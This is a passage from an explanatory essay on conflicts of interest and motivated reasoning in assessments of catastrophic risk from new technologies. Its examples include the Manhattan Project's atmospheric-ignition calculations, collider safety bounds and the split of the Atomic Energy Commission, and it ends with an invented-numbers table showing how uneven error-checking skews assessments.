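# Conflicts of interest and bias in assessments of catastrophic risk from new technologies

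## What a catastrophic-risk assessment is and who writes it

A catastrophic-risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely a project is to cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Physicists made one for the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others have since made them for particle colliders, for schemes to cool the planet artificially and for advanced AI. The assessor (the person or body that makes the judgement) very often belongs to the project, or to the field that wants it to go ahead. Such an assessor has a conflict of interest, which means that some other interest could improperly influence the judgement, whether or not it does. How worrying this is depends a good deal on whether events would ever show the judgement to be wrong, and usually they would not.

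### What an assessment contains

An assessor begins by listing the ways the project could end in disaster. If the assessor leaves one out, it gets no analysis, however careful the rest of the work is.

Each route on the list then needs an argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) divides such arguments into theory, model and calculation, using the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth. The theory is general background knowledge, such as Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to the case. It includes the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, along with decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculation uses the model to find the probability of impact. The theory and model don't have to be exactly right, only good enough for the question. Somebody has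 to decide what is good enough, and a reader who sees only the final number learns very little about those decisions.

The conclusion can be an estimate, a bound or a flat statement that there is no risk. A risk estimate is a figure for how probable the harm is. A risk bound is a figure that the assessor argues the probability does not exceed, though the true value may be far lower, or zero. People often confuse the two. Suppose a thousand lorries have crossed a new bridge without trouble. That record supports a bound of roughly three in a thousand on the chance that the next lorry brings the bridge down, but three in a thousand would be a poor estimate of that chance, since the bridge may be sound.

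Upper bounds on the risk of catastrophe work in much the same way. The physicist Adrian Kent explains in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that they rest on the absence of something we should expect to observe if the risk were larger than a certain value. The absence doesn't show how far below that value the risk lies. Kent advises reading a bound pessimistically, by asking whether one would still go ahead if the probability were known to equal it. If not, the bound is not enough by itself, though it may still strengthen a case that has other support.

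Ord and colleagues point out that a statement of no risk, which looks like the strongest of these conclusions, means only that a catastrophe is impossible if the argument is sound.

### Why outcomes seldom correct it

A badly calibrated weather forecaster will find out within a season, but someone assessing a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record to learn from. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* suggests that people may underestimate extinction risks for this reason. It cites research on flood plains, where managers seem to worry only about floods up to the size of the worst in recent memory.

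When a project goes ahead without disaster, its safe outcome is little evidence of how risky it was. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and another at one in a thousand. If nothing happens, the first had given that outcome a probability of 99.9999 per cent and the second 99.9 per cent. An observer who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the first by about 50.02 to 49.98. Rejecting the higher figure at the 95 per cent level that scientists customarily use would take about 3,000 safe and independent repetitions.

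Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an investment that earns $10 with 98 per cent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 per cent probability. It loses about $10 a time on average, yet it can look like a steady winner for years. He also cites the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a trader who went six years without a bad quarter, made close to $80 million, and then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe. That trader could still reconsider his methods, but no one could after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Time magazine reported that just before the first atomic test a distinguished scientist offered odds of ten to one that the bomb would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and called the bet "uncollectible".

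So an assessor who greatly understates a risk will almost always appear to have been right, and one who greatly overstates it won't be proved wrong either if the warning stops the project.

### Expected loss

For most purposes, a probability of one in a million is small enough to ignore, but the size of the possible harm also matters. The usual way to account for both is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 8,000 deaths. The actual outcome would be either no deaths, which is almost certain, or 8 billion. The expected loss is an average over imagined repetitions, and it lets us compare the risk with ordinary hazards.

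One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was at most two in a hundred million. Kent multiplied this bound by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the physicists' panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population.

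De Rujula's complaint has some merit, since multiplying an upper bound on the risk by the population gives only an upper bound on expected deaths, and Kent says the risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct. But Kent was asking whether the bound would be reassuring without relying on theory, and for that purpose the multiplication seems fair and, if anything, lenient. Risk analysts normally assume that people dislike gambling with large losses, and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. On those assumptions, a two-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120 people. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Kent concedes that including them is controversial, but his admittedly crude estimate, which assumes ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years, multiplies the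 loss by ten million. Expected loss also does not count a project's benefits, which might be large enough to justify a risk that is not negligible.

Suppose an assessor estimates the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people at one in a million, when it is really one in a hundred thousand. The expected loss is then 80,000 deaths instead of 8,000. The catastrophe probably won't happen at either level of risk, so a safe outcome won't show readers that the estimate was wrong.

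### Following the argument or taking someone's word

A reader with the right training can check the argument in a report of this kind by going through the list of disasters, asking whether the theory applies, looking for anything the model omits, and redoing the calculations. The more fully a reader can do this, the less it matters who wrote the report. Everyone else relies on the report as testimony, so its value to them depends on whether the authors are competent, whether they looked hard for bad news, and whether they would have reported any they found.

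Ministers and judges can rarely check a risk assessment themselves, and neither can most scientists outside their own specialty. After the Second World War, Hans Bethe, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb for three years, told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. The senators could hardly check the nuclear physics themselves, so they had to decide how much to trust Bethe's word given his work on the bomb.

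Readers also often take on trust, without noticing, a judgement about how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Kent complains that this is decided ad hoc, by the personal criteria of whichever scientists the heads of an experimental facility choose to consult, and that expertise in physics does not bring expertise in risk analysis or public policy.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Bethe was reassuring the senators about what was probably the first catastrophe of this kind that scientists seriously examined. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe describes how the concern arose. In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was discussing a bomb that would use the heat of a fission explosion (splitting heavy nuclei) to start fusion (joining light ones). Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen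 nuclei can react and release a lot of energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen react, the burning might spread around the world.

Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. (*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball's article in Nautilus, dates this meeting to July 1943, which fits poorly with Bethe's memory that the question was raised at Berkeley and answered within days or weeks.) Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study it more fully, and Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported the results in August 1946, a year after the first test.

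Their argument compares two rates. A fire can spread only if the nuclear reactions in each newly heated region produce energy faster than the region loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The authors did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately overestimated the rate by assuming a reaction every time two nuclei came into contact. Even then, according to the summary that Inside Science quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains". The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but the bombs then under consideration could not produce them. The authors also considered hydrogen nuclei in steam thrown up from the oceans, and judged these less dangerous than nitrogen.

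The report's conclusion is more cautious than this suggests. It says that a spreading nitrogen reaction is unreasonable to expect, but it leaves open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way the analysis does not cover. It recommends further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. It gives no numerical probability of catastrophe.

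In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck nevertheless published a probability, in an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world proved greater than three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. The number has changed in retellings. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

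Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses, and nothing in it yields a probability. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. Nautilus adds a reason to distrust the interview, since many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent still thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected such a damaging story.

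If Kent is right, a senior figure in the project treated an actual three-in-a-million risk as roughly the highest acceptable. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. By Bethe's account, even Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, was relying on what others told him.

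The public had heard about the calculations from Bethe, who told the Senate that ignition was "extremely unlikely," and from Buck, who reported Compton's figure of three in a million. When people raised the alarm again in the 1970s, Bethe said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" and was simply impossible. An outsider comparing these statements would have had trouble telling that they were based on the same physics.

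The people who vouched for the bomb's safety were all building it. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts Konopinski's 1942 proposal that the designers of a fusion bomb investigate tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) includes the agenda of the first Los Alamos conference, in April 1943, which lists Teller speaking on the use of thermonuclear reactions and Bethe on testing the bomb and the damage to expect from it. Bethe also had a large part in designing the device that started the chain reaction. He told Horgan that at the first test he worried that the device would fail, but never that the air would burn.

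In fairness, they did examine the danger, and it was Teller, who wanted a fusion bomb more than anyone, who raised it. But because the work was secret, nobody outside the project could check the answer before July 1945. Bethe (1946) then argued the case publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called the concern "very well taken". The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller stayed secret until February 1973.

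The experimental evidence it had called for came later still. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a recheck by the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Batzel directed. By then physicists had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react near the energy at which they can fuse. Livermore's staff assumed reaction rates well above the measured ones and simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy, and Batzel called ignition of the air or the sea "completely impossible". His laboratory designed thermonuclear weapons, so the verdict again came from an interested party, but the nitrogen measurements had appeared in *Physical Review*, where physicists with no part in weapons work could examine them.

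## What counts as a conflict of interest

Calling Batzel's laboratory an interested party describes its staff's position and doesn't accuse any of them of slanting the answer. People tend to hear an accusation anyway, so "conflict of interest" needs a careful definition.

### Primary and secondary interests

The most widely used definition in medicine goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. The US Institute of Medicine, whose committee included Thompson, adopted it with small changes in a 2009 report. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement or actions about a primary one.

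The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a doctor it is the patient's health, and for a researcher, the validity of the research. For someone assessing a catastrophic risk, it is giving the people who would bear the risk a true account of its size. Secondary interests include money, promotion, prestige and the wish to help friends or students. Most are legitimate, and a project would probably never get built if nobody had such interests in it. These interests become a problem only when they influence a judgement more than they should.

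The definition requires only a risk, so a judge whose brother is suing somebody has a conflict of interest in that case, even if she would rule the same way for a stranger.

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money sway them, or ask their critics to judge the work instead. According to the National Academies chapter, outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Many of the people affected by the work can't judge it, and those who can may not manage to until the damage has happened, which would be too late if the risk is extinction.

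Conflicts also vary in severity, which the chapter rates by six factors. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The other three concern the possible harm: the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is. Catastrophic-risk assessments score badly on several of these. The consequences could reach everybody, which makes a conflict more serious but no more likely to sway the assessor. The assessor also has wide discretion over which disasters to list and what to leave out of the model, and events will almost never show that the assessor was wrong.

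The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), prefers the older legal definition, under which a person has a conflict if they have a duty to serve someone or perform a role, and incentives or loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He objects that "undue influence" is hard to detect, and that Thompson's wording therefore tends to discourage regulation. Rodwin's definition usefully raises the question of whom the assessor has a duty to. The law sometimes lets a person with a conflict continue if they disclose it and the party they serve consents, as a client can with a lawyer. It is hard to see how the world's population could give a laboratory that consent.

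Others doubt that we can always say which interest is primary. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, point out that doctors also have duties to research, to their employers and to their own children, and that these sometimes rightly come first. They cite an Australian fertility company that tells its physicians, in its code of conduct, that their primary responsibility is to the company and its shareholders. A laboratory director who has promised to deliver a machine is in a similar position, since the promise is part of the job. But when the director signs the safety report, readers take it as a statement about the danger, and for that purpose it seems clear enough that accuracy comes first.

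### Bias, misconduct, expertise and values

Bias is a systematic skew in judgement, and a conflict of interest is one possible cause of it. Either can occur without the other. An assessor who owns shares in a project may still judge it without bias, while one with nothing to gain may be too reassuring about its risks because the field's textbooks are.

Misconduct is something a person does, such as hiding a result. When a gift has actually distorted someone's judgement, the National Academies chapter treats that as a different kind of offence, which calls for different procedures. It also criticises the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that people have an actual conflict only once they have given in to it.

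Knowing a lot about a subject is not a conflict either. Understanding how nitrogen burns gives a nuclear physicist no reason to prefer one answer to another. But she usually also has a career, a laboratory and friends in the field, and some of those may give her such a reason.

People often fail to distinguish misjudging a risk from being willing to accept it. Suppose everyone agrees that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing us all. A person who would gain a benefit *b* from it, and would lose *L* by dying, has reason to accept any probability of death below *b/L*. That threshold might be one in 10,000 for a physicist who has waited twenty years for the result, and one in ten million for someone who will never hear of it. The physicist would then favor the experiment and the other person would oppose it, even though both have the probability right, because the physicist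 gets most of the benefit.

Two people with nothing to gain may still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because one cares more about knowledge for its own sake. This is a difference of values. A conflict of interest arises when a physicist who stands to gain from an experiment decides for everyone that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. A report that concludes "the experiment is safe" combines a judgement about how large the risk is with a judgement about whether it is acceptable, and a reader can't separate the two. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), argues that whether an experiment is unreasonably dangerous is ultimately a legal question, because balancing people's rights and interests is the job of courts, not scientists. This fits Kent's complaint that physicists set the acceptable level of risk by personal criteria.

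### Personal, institutional and field-wide interests

Rodwin divides conflicts of interest into those of self-interest and those of divided loyalty. A doctor who sells the medicines she prescribes has a conflict of self-interest. A doctor who enrols her own patient in a clinical trial has divided loyalties, even if she earns nothing from it, because the trial is meant to produce knowledge and the patient came for treatment.

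Organisations can have conflicts of interest too. Rodwin gives the example of an institution that evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale. Even if no one on the staff has invested in the medicine, their employer's budget depends on its sale, and their jobs depend on it less directly.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, has a finer classification. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of its guideline programme, describes a payment as "specific" if it comes from the maker of the product under review and "non-specific" if it comes from the wider industry. The non-specific category comes close to the conflict that matters most with new technologies, a field-wide stake, in which nearly everyone competent to judge a project gains if it goes ahead. The usual remedy for a conflict is to replace the person who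 has it, but when the stake is field-wide the replacement has the same interest, as happens when particle physicists review a particle collider.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an institution with a conflict built into its duties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to continue the weapons programme, promote the private use of atomic energy, and protect the public from the hazards of commercial nuclear power. In a short history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, describes these functions as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

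A member of the US Atomic Energy Commission could have a conflict of interest without owning shares in a reactor company. Strict safety rules would make reactors more expensive, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the industry's growth an urgent national goal. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. Whether or not they were right about a particular rule, the public could not easily tell if the Commission had set a limit because the evidence supported it or because the industry could afford it.

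By 1974, according to another NRC history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, write that the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulating civilian nuclear power. The other agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

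Separating the agencies removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power, but a later government could bring some of it back. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, a deadline enforced by limits on the fees it can recover (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes an executive order telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) reported for CNN that an internal document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, and experts told her that the agency was losing its independence.

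The NRC disputes this. Its chair, Ho Nieh, argued that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster, and *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports his defence of the agency's autonomy. Slow regulation does impose real costs, and a deadline does not require the agency to approve an application. A new rule is more awkward for the NRC, because it lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Department of Energy inherited the other half of the old Commission. Opponents fear that the rule will bypass independent oversight, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC insists it will still review every application independently.

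### Does it have to involve money?

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers in research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with this case as a warning. If beliefs, training and ambition all count as conflicts of interest, then everyone has one, and payment from a tobacco company seems no more serious than the rest.

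Three rules of thumb have been proposed for telling a conflict of interest from a mere interest. First, a conflict can be removed, at least in theory. An investigator can sell shares, for example, but nobody can shed their scientific training. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Industry money favours the industry's product, but someone who wants academic glory can find it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict's influence can spread well beyond one person, as the influence of tobacco money did through research on second-hand smoke.

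Bero and Grundy do recognise some conflicts of interest that don't involve money, such as a scientist reviewing a spouse's grant application. Some evidence supports their worry about broadening the definition further. They cite an analysis of experts who had to stand aside from US Food and Drug Administration committees because of "intellectual" conflicts. Every case led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to stand aside for supporting a product.

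Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial interests. People will do a great deal for status or to avoid disapproval. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity about how the disease progresses. Money and status are also hard to separate, since a drug company that pays a doctor to advise it is also recognising her as an expert. Non-financial interests can sometimes be managed. For example, a committee member who has the disease that a new drug treats can declare this, and the committee can limit her vote.

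Rodwin sides with Bero and Grundy. In the BMJ debate *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018), he places career advancement, reputation and good relations with future funders outside the legal concept of a conflict of interest. He argues that scientists reveal their intellectual leanings in what they publish and that routine debate corrects them, but that readers often don't know who funded the work.

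That argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for medicine. Routine debate corrects a bias when some people in the field lean the other way, or when later results settle the matter. When a whole field shares a stake, few people in it lean the other way, and a safe outcome does almost nothing to settle whether the risk was assessed correctly. Bero and Grundy's rules of thumb also give a mixed answer. A particle physicist can't stop being a particle physicist, which suggests an interest rather than a conflict of interest. But the wish to see a new collider run pushes in one direction and affects a whole discipline, which suggests a conflict. Whether the push has a predictable direction seems the better guide. If we can tell in advance which answer would suit the assessor, and other people are relying on that answer, it matters little whether the reward would be money. Bero and Grundy are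 still right that a scientist's religion or discipline shouldn't disqualify her when nobody can say which way it would push her.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a theorist has spent fifteen years on a theory that only one proposed experiment can test. Under Rodwin's list she has no conflict of interest, because a career is not a financial tie. Under Thompson's definition she has one as soon as the laboratory asks her to help write its safety report, which seems more sensible. If she only offers an opinion informally, she has an interest but no conflict, because no one is relying on her judgement.

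A retired employee of the company building the technology is harder to classify. Under NICE's rules a payment counts as current for twelve months, so a salary that stopped two years ago would no longer count, but shares he still owns would. A pension that the company must pay whatever happens gives him little reason to be biased either way, but he may have old friends there and a reputation that rests on the company's earlier safety record. He can also speak without fear of dismissal, and he knows things that outsiders don't. If he left after a quarrel, he may resent the company. To judge whether he has a conflict of interest, we would need to know which of these facts apply, not just that he used to work there.

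A critic has written a book about the danger of a project and is suing to stop it. Her royalties are a financial interest, and NICE also counts a strong public statement or an office in an advocacy group as a non-financial interest. She may well have believed in the danger before she had anything to gain from it, but she now has more to lose by changing her mind. Everyone can see her position as a litigant, and the court expects her to argue one side and will hear the other. If she joined a panel meant to give a neutral verdict, she would have a serious conflict of interest, just as the project's own lawyer would.

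A safety researcher whose grants will continue only while funders take the danger seriously also has a conflict of interest. As with the theorist, others rely on her judgement, and her interest would push it in a predictable direction. The whole field may have the same conflict if everyone who studies a danger full time draws a salary from concern about it. The rewards need not be financial. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, notes that a moral stand can win recognition from colleagues who share it, and warning of a danger could do the same. Funders have little reason to support research on a trivial danger, and not much more to support research on a hopeless one, so the convenient finding for the researcher is that the danger is serious and that more research would help.

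Both sides' interests count as conflicts, but they are not necessarily equally severe. Severity depends on the sums at stake, how much discretion each person has, and who checks their work. An employee with shares in the AI company whose system she is assessing might have far more to lose than a researcher on an annual grant, or far less.

### The assessors live here too

A common reply to all this is that assessors share the planet's fate. Whatever a physicist might gain from an experiment, she can't enjoy it if the Earth is gone. Spelled out, the argument runs:

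1. If the project destroys the world, the assessor dies with everyone else.
2. Nothing the assessor could gain from the project is worth dying for.
3. So an assessor who saw a real danger would not want the project to go ahead.
4. Someone who would not want a dangerous project to go ahead has no reason to understate its danger.
5. So assessors have no reason to err towards reassurance, and we can rely on what they tell us.

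The opening premise holds only for disasters that harm everyone. An engineered disease or a failed attempt to cool the climate might kill hundreds of millions of people while leaving the assessor's own country largely unharmed.

An assessor can have a conflict of interest even when the disaster would kill everyone, including her, because she keeps a large share of the benefit while the loss falls on the whole population. She may sincerely think that nothing is worth dying for and still accept a small chance of dying, as people do whenever they get into a car. A physicist who would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death for her result has no selfish reason to object to any smaller risk. For a world of 8 billion people, a one-in-10,000 risk means an expected 800,000 deaths. Fear for her own life should make her oppose a project with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but it gives her very little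 reason to worry about whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Most disputes over these assessments concern probabilities in that lower range, so the argument that assessors would die too is weakest where people most often use it.

The timing of rewards and harms also matters. If the project goes ahead, a paper, a promotion or a higher share price will probably follow within a few years. The disaster is improbable and hard to picture, and it may have no predictable date. Someone who compared the two calmly might judge the disaster worse, but the prospect of a likely reward soon may make that comparison difficult.

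The argument also assumes that assessors understate risk deliberately, but most of the worry about conflicts of interest is about people who don't know they are biased. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because even the biased person is unaware of it. An assessor who badly wants the experiment to run may check an alarming calculation more often than a reassuring one, and end up sincerely believing that there is no danger. Her wish to stay alive can't correct this, because it only makes her avoid dangers she believes in.

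The argument does give us reason to think that deliberate concealment is less likely. As Bero and Grundy recount, tobacco companies spent decades suppressing research that threatened their interests, and the harm fell largely on their customers. But an assessor who privately believed that a project had a substantial chance of killing everyone, including her own children, would have an overwhelming reason to speak up. So when physicists say they are not worried, we can usually assume they mean it. Bethe's calm about the risk of igniting the atmosphere at the first atomic test is good evidence that he believed his own calculation, but much weaker evidence that the calculation was right.

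## How an interest can bend an honest judgement

An assessor who sincerely believes a biased conclusion may have reached it through motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or checks the evidence.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the usual starting point for research on this kind of bias, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Someone can have both at once, and most assessors who work for a project probably do.

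Kunda's main claim is that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. Having built the case, they feel objective. They don't notice that what they wanted affected which facts and rules came to mind, or that they might have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

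Strong evidence can override what people want to believe. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), people seem most prone to motivated reasoning when information is ambiguous and easy to interpret the way they want. The chance that an untried technology will cause an unprecedented disaster is far more open to interpretation than whether a bridge has collapsed.

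### Searching, weighing and stopping

A wish can first affect which evidence a person looks for. Kunda suggests, for example, that people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. There is some evidence for this step, but it is rather weak. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people remember welcome information slightly better on average and prefer to read things they agree with, but both effects vary a lot between studies. People sometimes seek out evidence against their views to rebut it.

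Committing to an answer also affects how people search for further evidence. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made an initial choice about what they saw and could then gather more information before making a final decision. They gathered more from the option they had already chosen, especially if they felt confident. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. A laboratory that announces its machine is safe and then studies the question further chooses what evidence to gather, so the same bias could arise.

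The research is stronger on the next step, weighing the evidence. Yudkowsky, citing the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, writes that we ask whether the evidence allows us to believe a conclusion we like, but whether it compels us to believe one we dislike. Middling evidence will pass the first test and fail the second, so two people can read the same page and reach opposite views, each using a standard that sounds reasonable.

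In Kunda's 1987 experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risks as mild. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers who disliked a finding about caffeine and disease listed fewer strengths in the methods behind it. They could still tell the strong parts of the methods from the weak parts, but rated all of them somewhat lower. So a careful, detailed critique of an alarming paper doesn't show that the critic was impartial.

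The last step is deciding when to stop gathering evidence. Decision Science News describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) in which people turned over cards to learn about a student. If they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards. In another Ditto and Lopez experiment, people tested their saliva with a paper strip that was supposed to change colour. Those who believed an unchanged strip meant a medical problem waited longer for the change, and more of them repeated the test.

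*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) reports a more tightly controlled experiment on when people stop gathering evidence. Its 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory, each of which sometimes made the other product. They could watch for as long as they liked, and correct judgements earned a reward. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory and received a bonus for being in it, whatever they judged, so wishful judgements could only lose them money.

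Participants still favoured the welcome answer. They watched fewer items before deciding that they were in the factory they had invested in, and they misjudged 31 per cent of the unwelcome factories and 25 per cent of the welcome ones. A second group of 92 people behaved in the same way. A model of the results suggests that participants started out leaning slightly towards the welcome answer and also gave more weight to evidence for it. Further evidence would correct the initial leaning, but the uneven weighting could make the bias grow as the evidence came in. If that holds for longer tasks, giving a biased assessor another six months may not help much.

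Fear can have the opposite effect. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* used a version of the same game and found that participants who felt threatened needed less evidence than a control group to conclude that they were in the bad factory. So an assessor who already fears a technology might conclude too early that it is dangerous.

People's earlier beliefs could also explain many of these findings. What people want to be true is usually close to what they already believe, and it is sensible to look harder at a claim that contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence. If a calculation implied that a teaspoon of seawater could explode, any competent physicist would recheck it, whether or not she had an interest in the result. Kunda concedes that earlier beliefs could explain some of the studies she reviews, though the comparison with men in the caffeine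 experiments is evidence against that explanation there. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and then had them rate the methods of an invented study. Both what people believed and what they wanted affected their ratings. Extra scrutiny of an alarming result in a risk assessment therefore isn't proof of bias, and may be what good practice required.

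### Where an assessment leaves room

An interest can first bias the assessment when the team lists the ways the project could end in disaster. Late in the work, someone might propose an odd scenario that would take three months to analyse properly but that the team could dismiss in one plausible sentence. If the team wants the project to go ahead, they will probably find that sentence convincing, and readers of the final report will never learn that the scenario came up.

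An interest can also bend a judgement through the choice of model and data. In an experiment by Ginossar and Trope, which Kunda reviews, participants estimated the chance that a green cab had caused an accident, given a witness who might be mistaken and the proportion of cabs that were green. People usually ignore that proportion, but participants asked to answer as the green company's lawyer used it, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Using the proportion is correct, so the role improved their reasoning. However, Kunda notes that the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought to use it if it had hurt their client.

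Even a general liking for a technology may affect which risks an assessor decides are small enough to ignore. Yudkowsky cites work by Finucane and colleagues (2000), who gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were larger judged the risks to be smaller, although they had learned nothing about the risks. An assessor who has spent ten years explaining a project's benefits to funders may underestimate its risks in the same way.

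Finally, the team has to decide when to stop work. Sanitioso and Kunda asked people how many athletic contests they would want to watch before predicting the season's final ranking. Those who expected watching to be hard work were more likely to believe that combining several contests sharply improves predictions, which implied that they could watch fairly few. That belief may have been sincere, but it also spared them effort. Risk assessors face deadlines and tedious calculations, so they too can have a reason to stop that has nothing to do with money or prestige.

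An assessor who deliberately overestimates the danger at each uncertain step, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did with nitrogen's reaction rate, is less likely to understate it by accident. But she still has to choose which steps count as uncertain, and overestimating those steps doesn't account for scenarios she left out.

### Uneven checking

Yudkowsky says that a reader of a paper on global catastrophe has to trust that its authors "did not unconsciously look just a little bit harder for mistakes" in equations that were leading to a conclusion they didn't want. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter.

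Suppose people who want their projects to go ahead write 1,000 draft assessments. Fifty overstate the danger and 50 understate it, so the drafts are unbiased as a group. The writers then recheck their work. They find 90 per cent of the overstatements, because an unwelcome result looks suspicious, but only 50 per cent of the understatements, which give the answer they hoped for. After they correct these, 5 overstatements and 25 understatements remain. Nobody has lied or made a new mistake, but five of every six remaining errors now understate the danger.

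The checking removed 70 of the 100 errors. An auditor would rightly conclude that the authors had not been careless, but the bias comes entirely from the 30 errors they didn't find.

A second check could help or make the imbalance worse, depending on who does it.

| Stage | Overstatements left | Understatements left |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 50 | 50 |
| After the authors recheck | 5 | 25 |
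| After the authors recheck again | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| After opponents do the second check instead | 2.5 | 2.5 |

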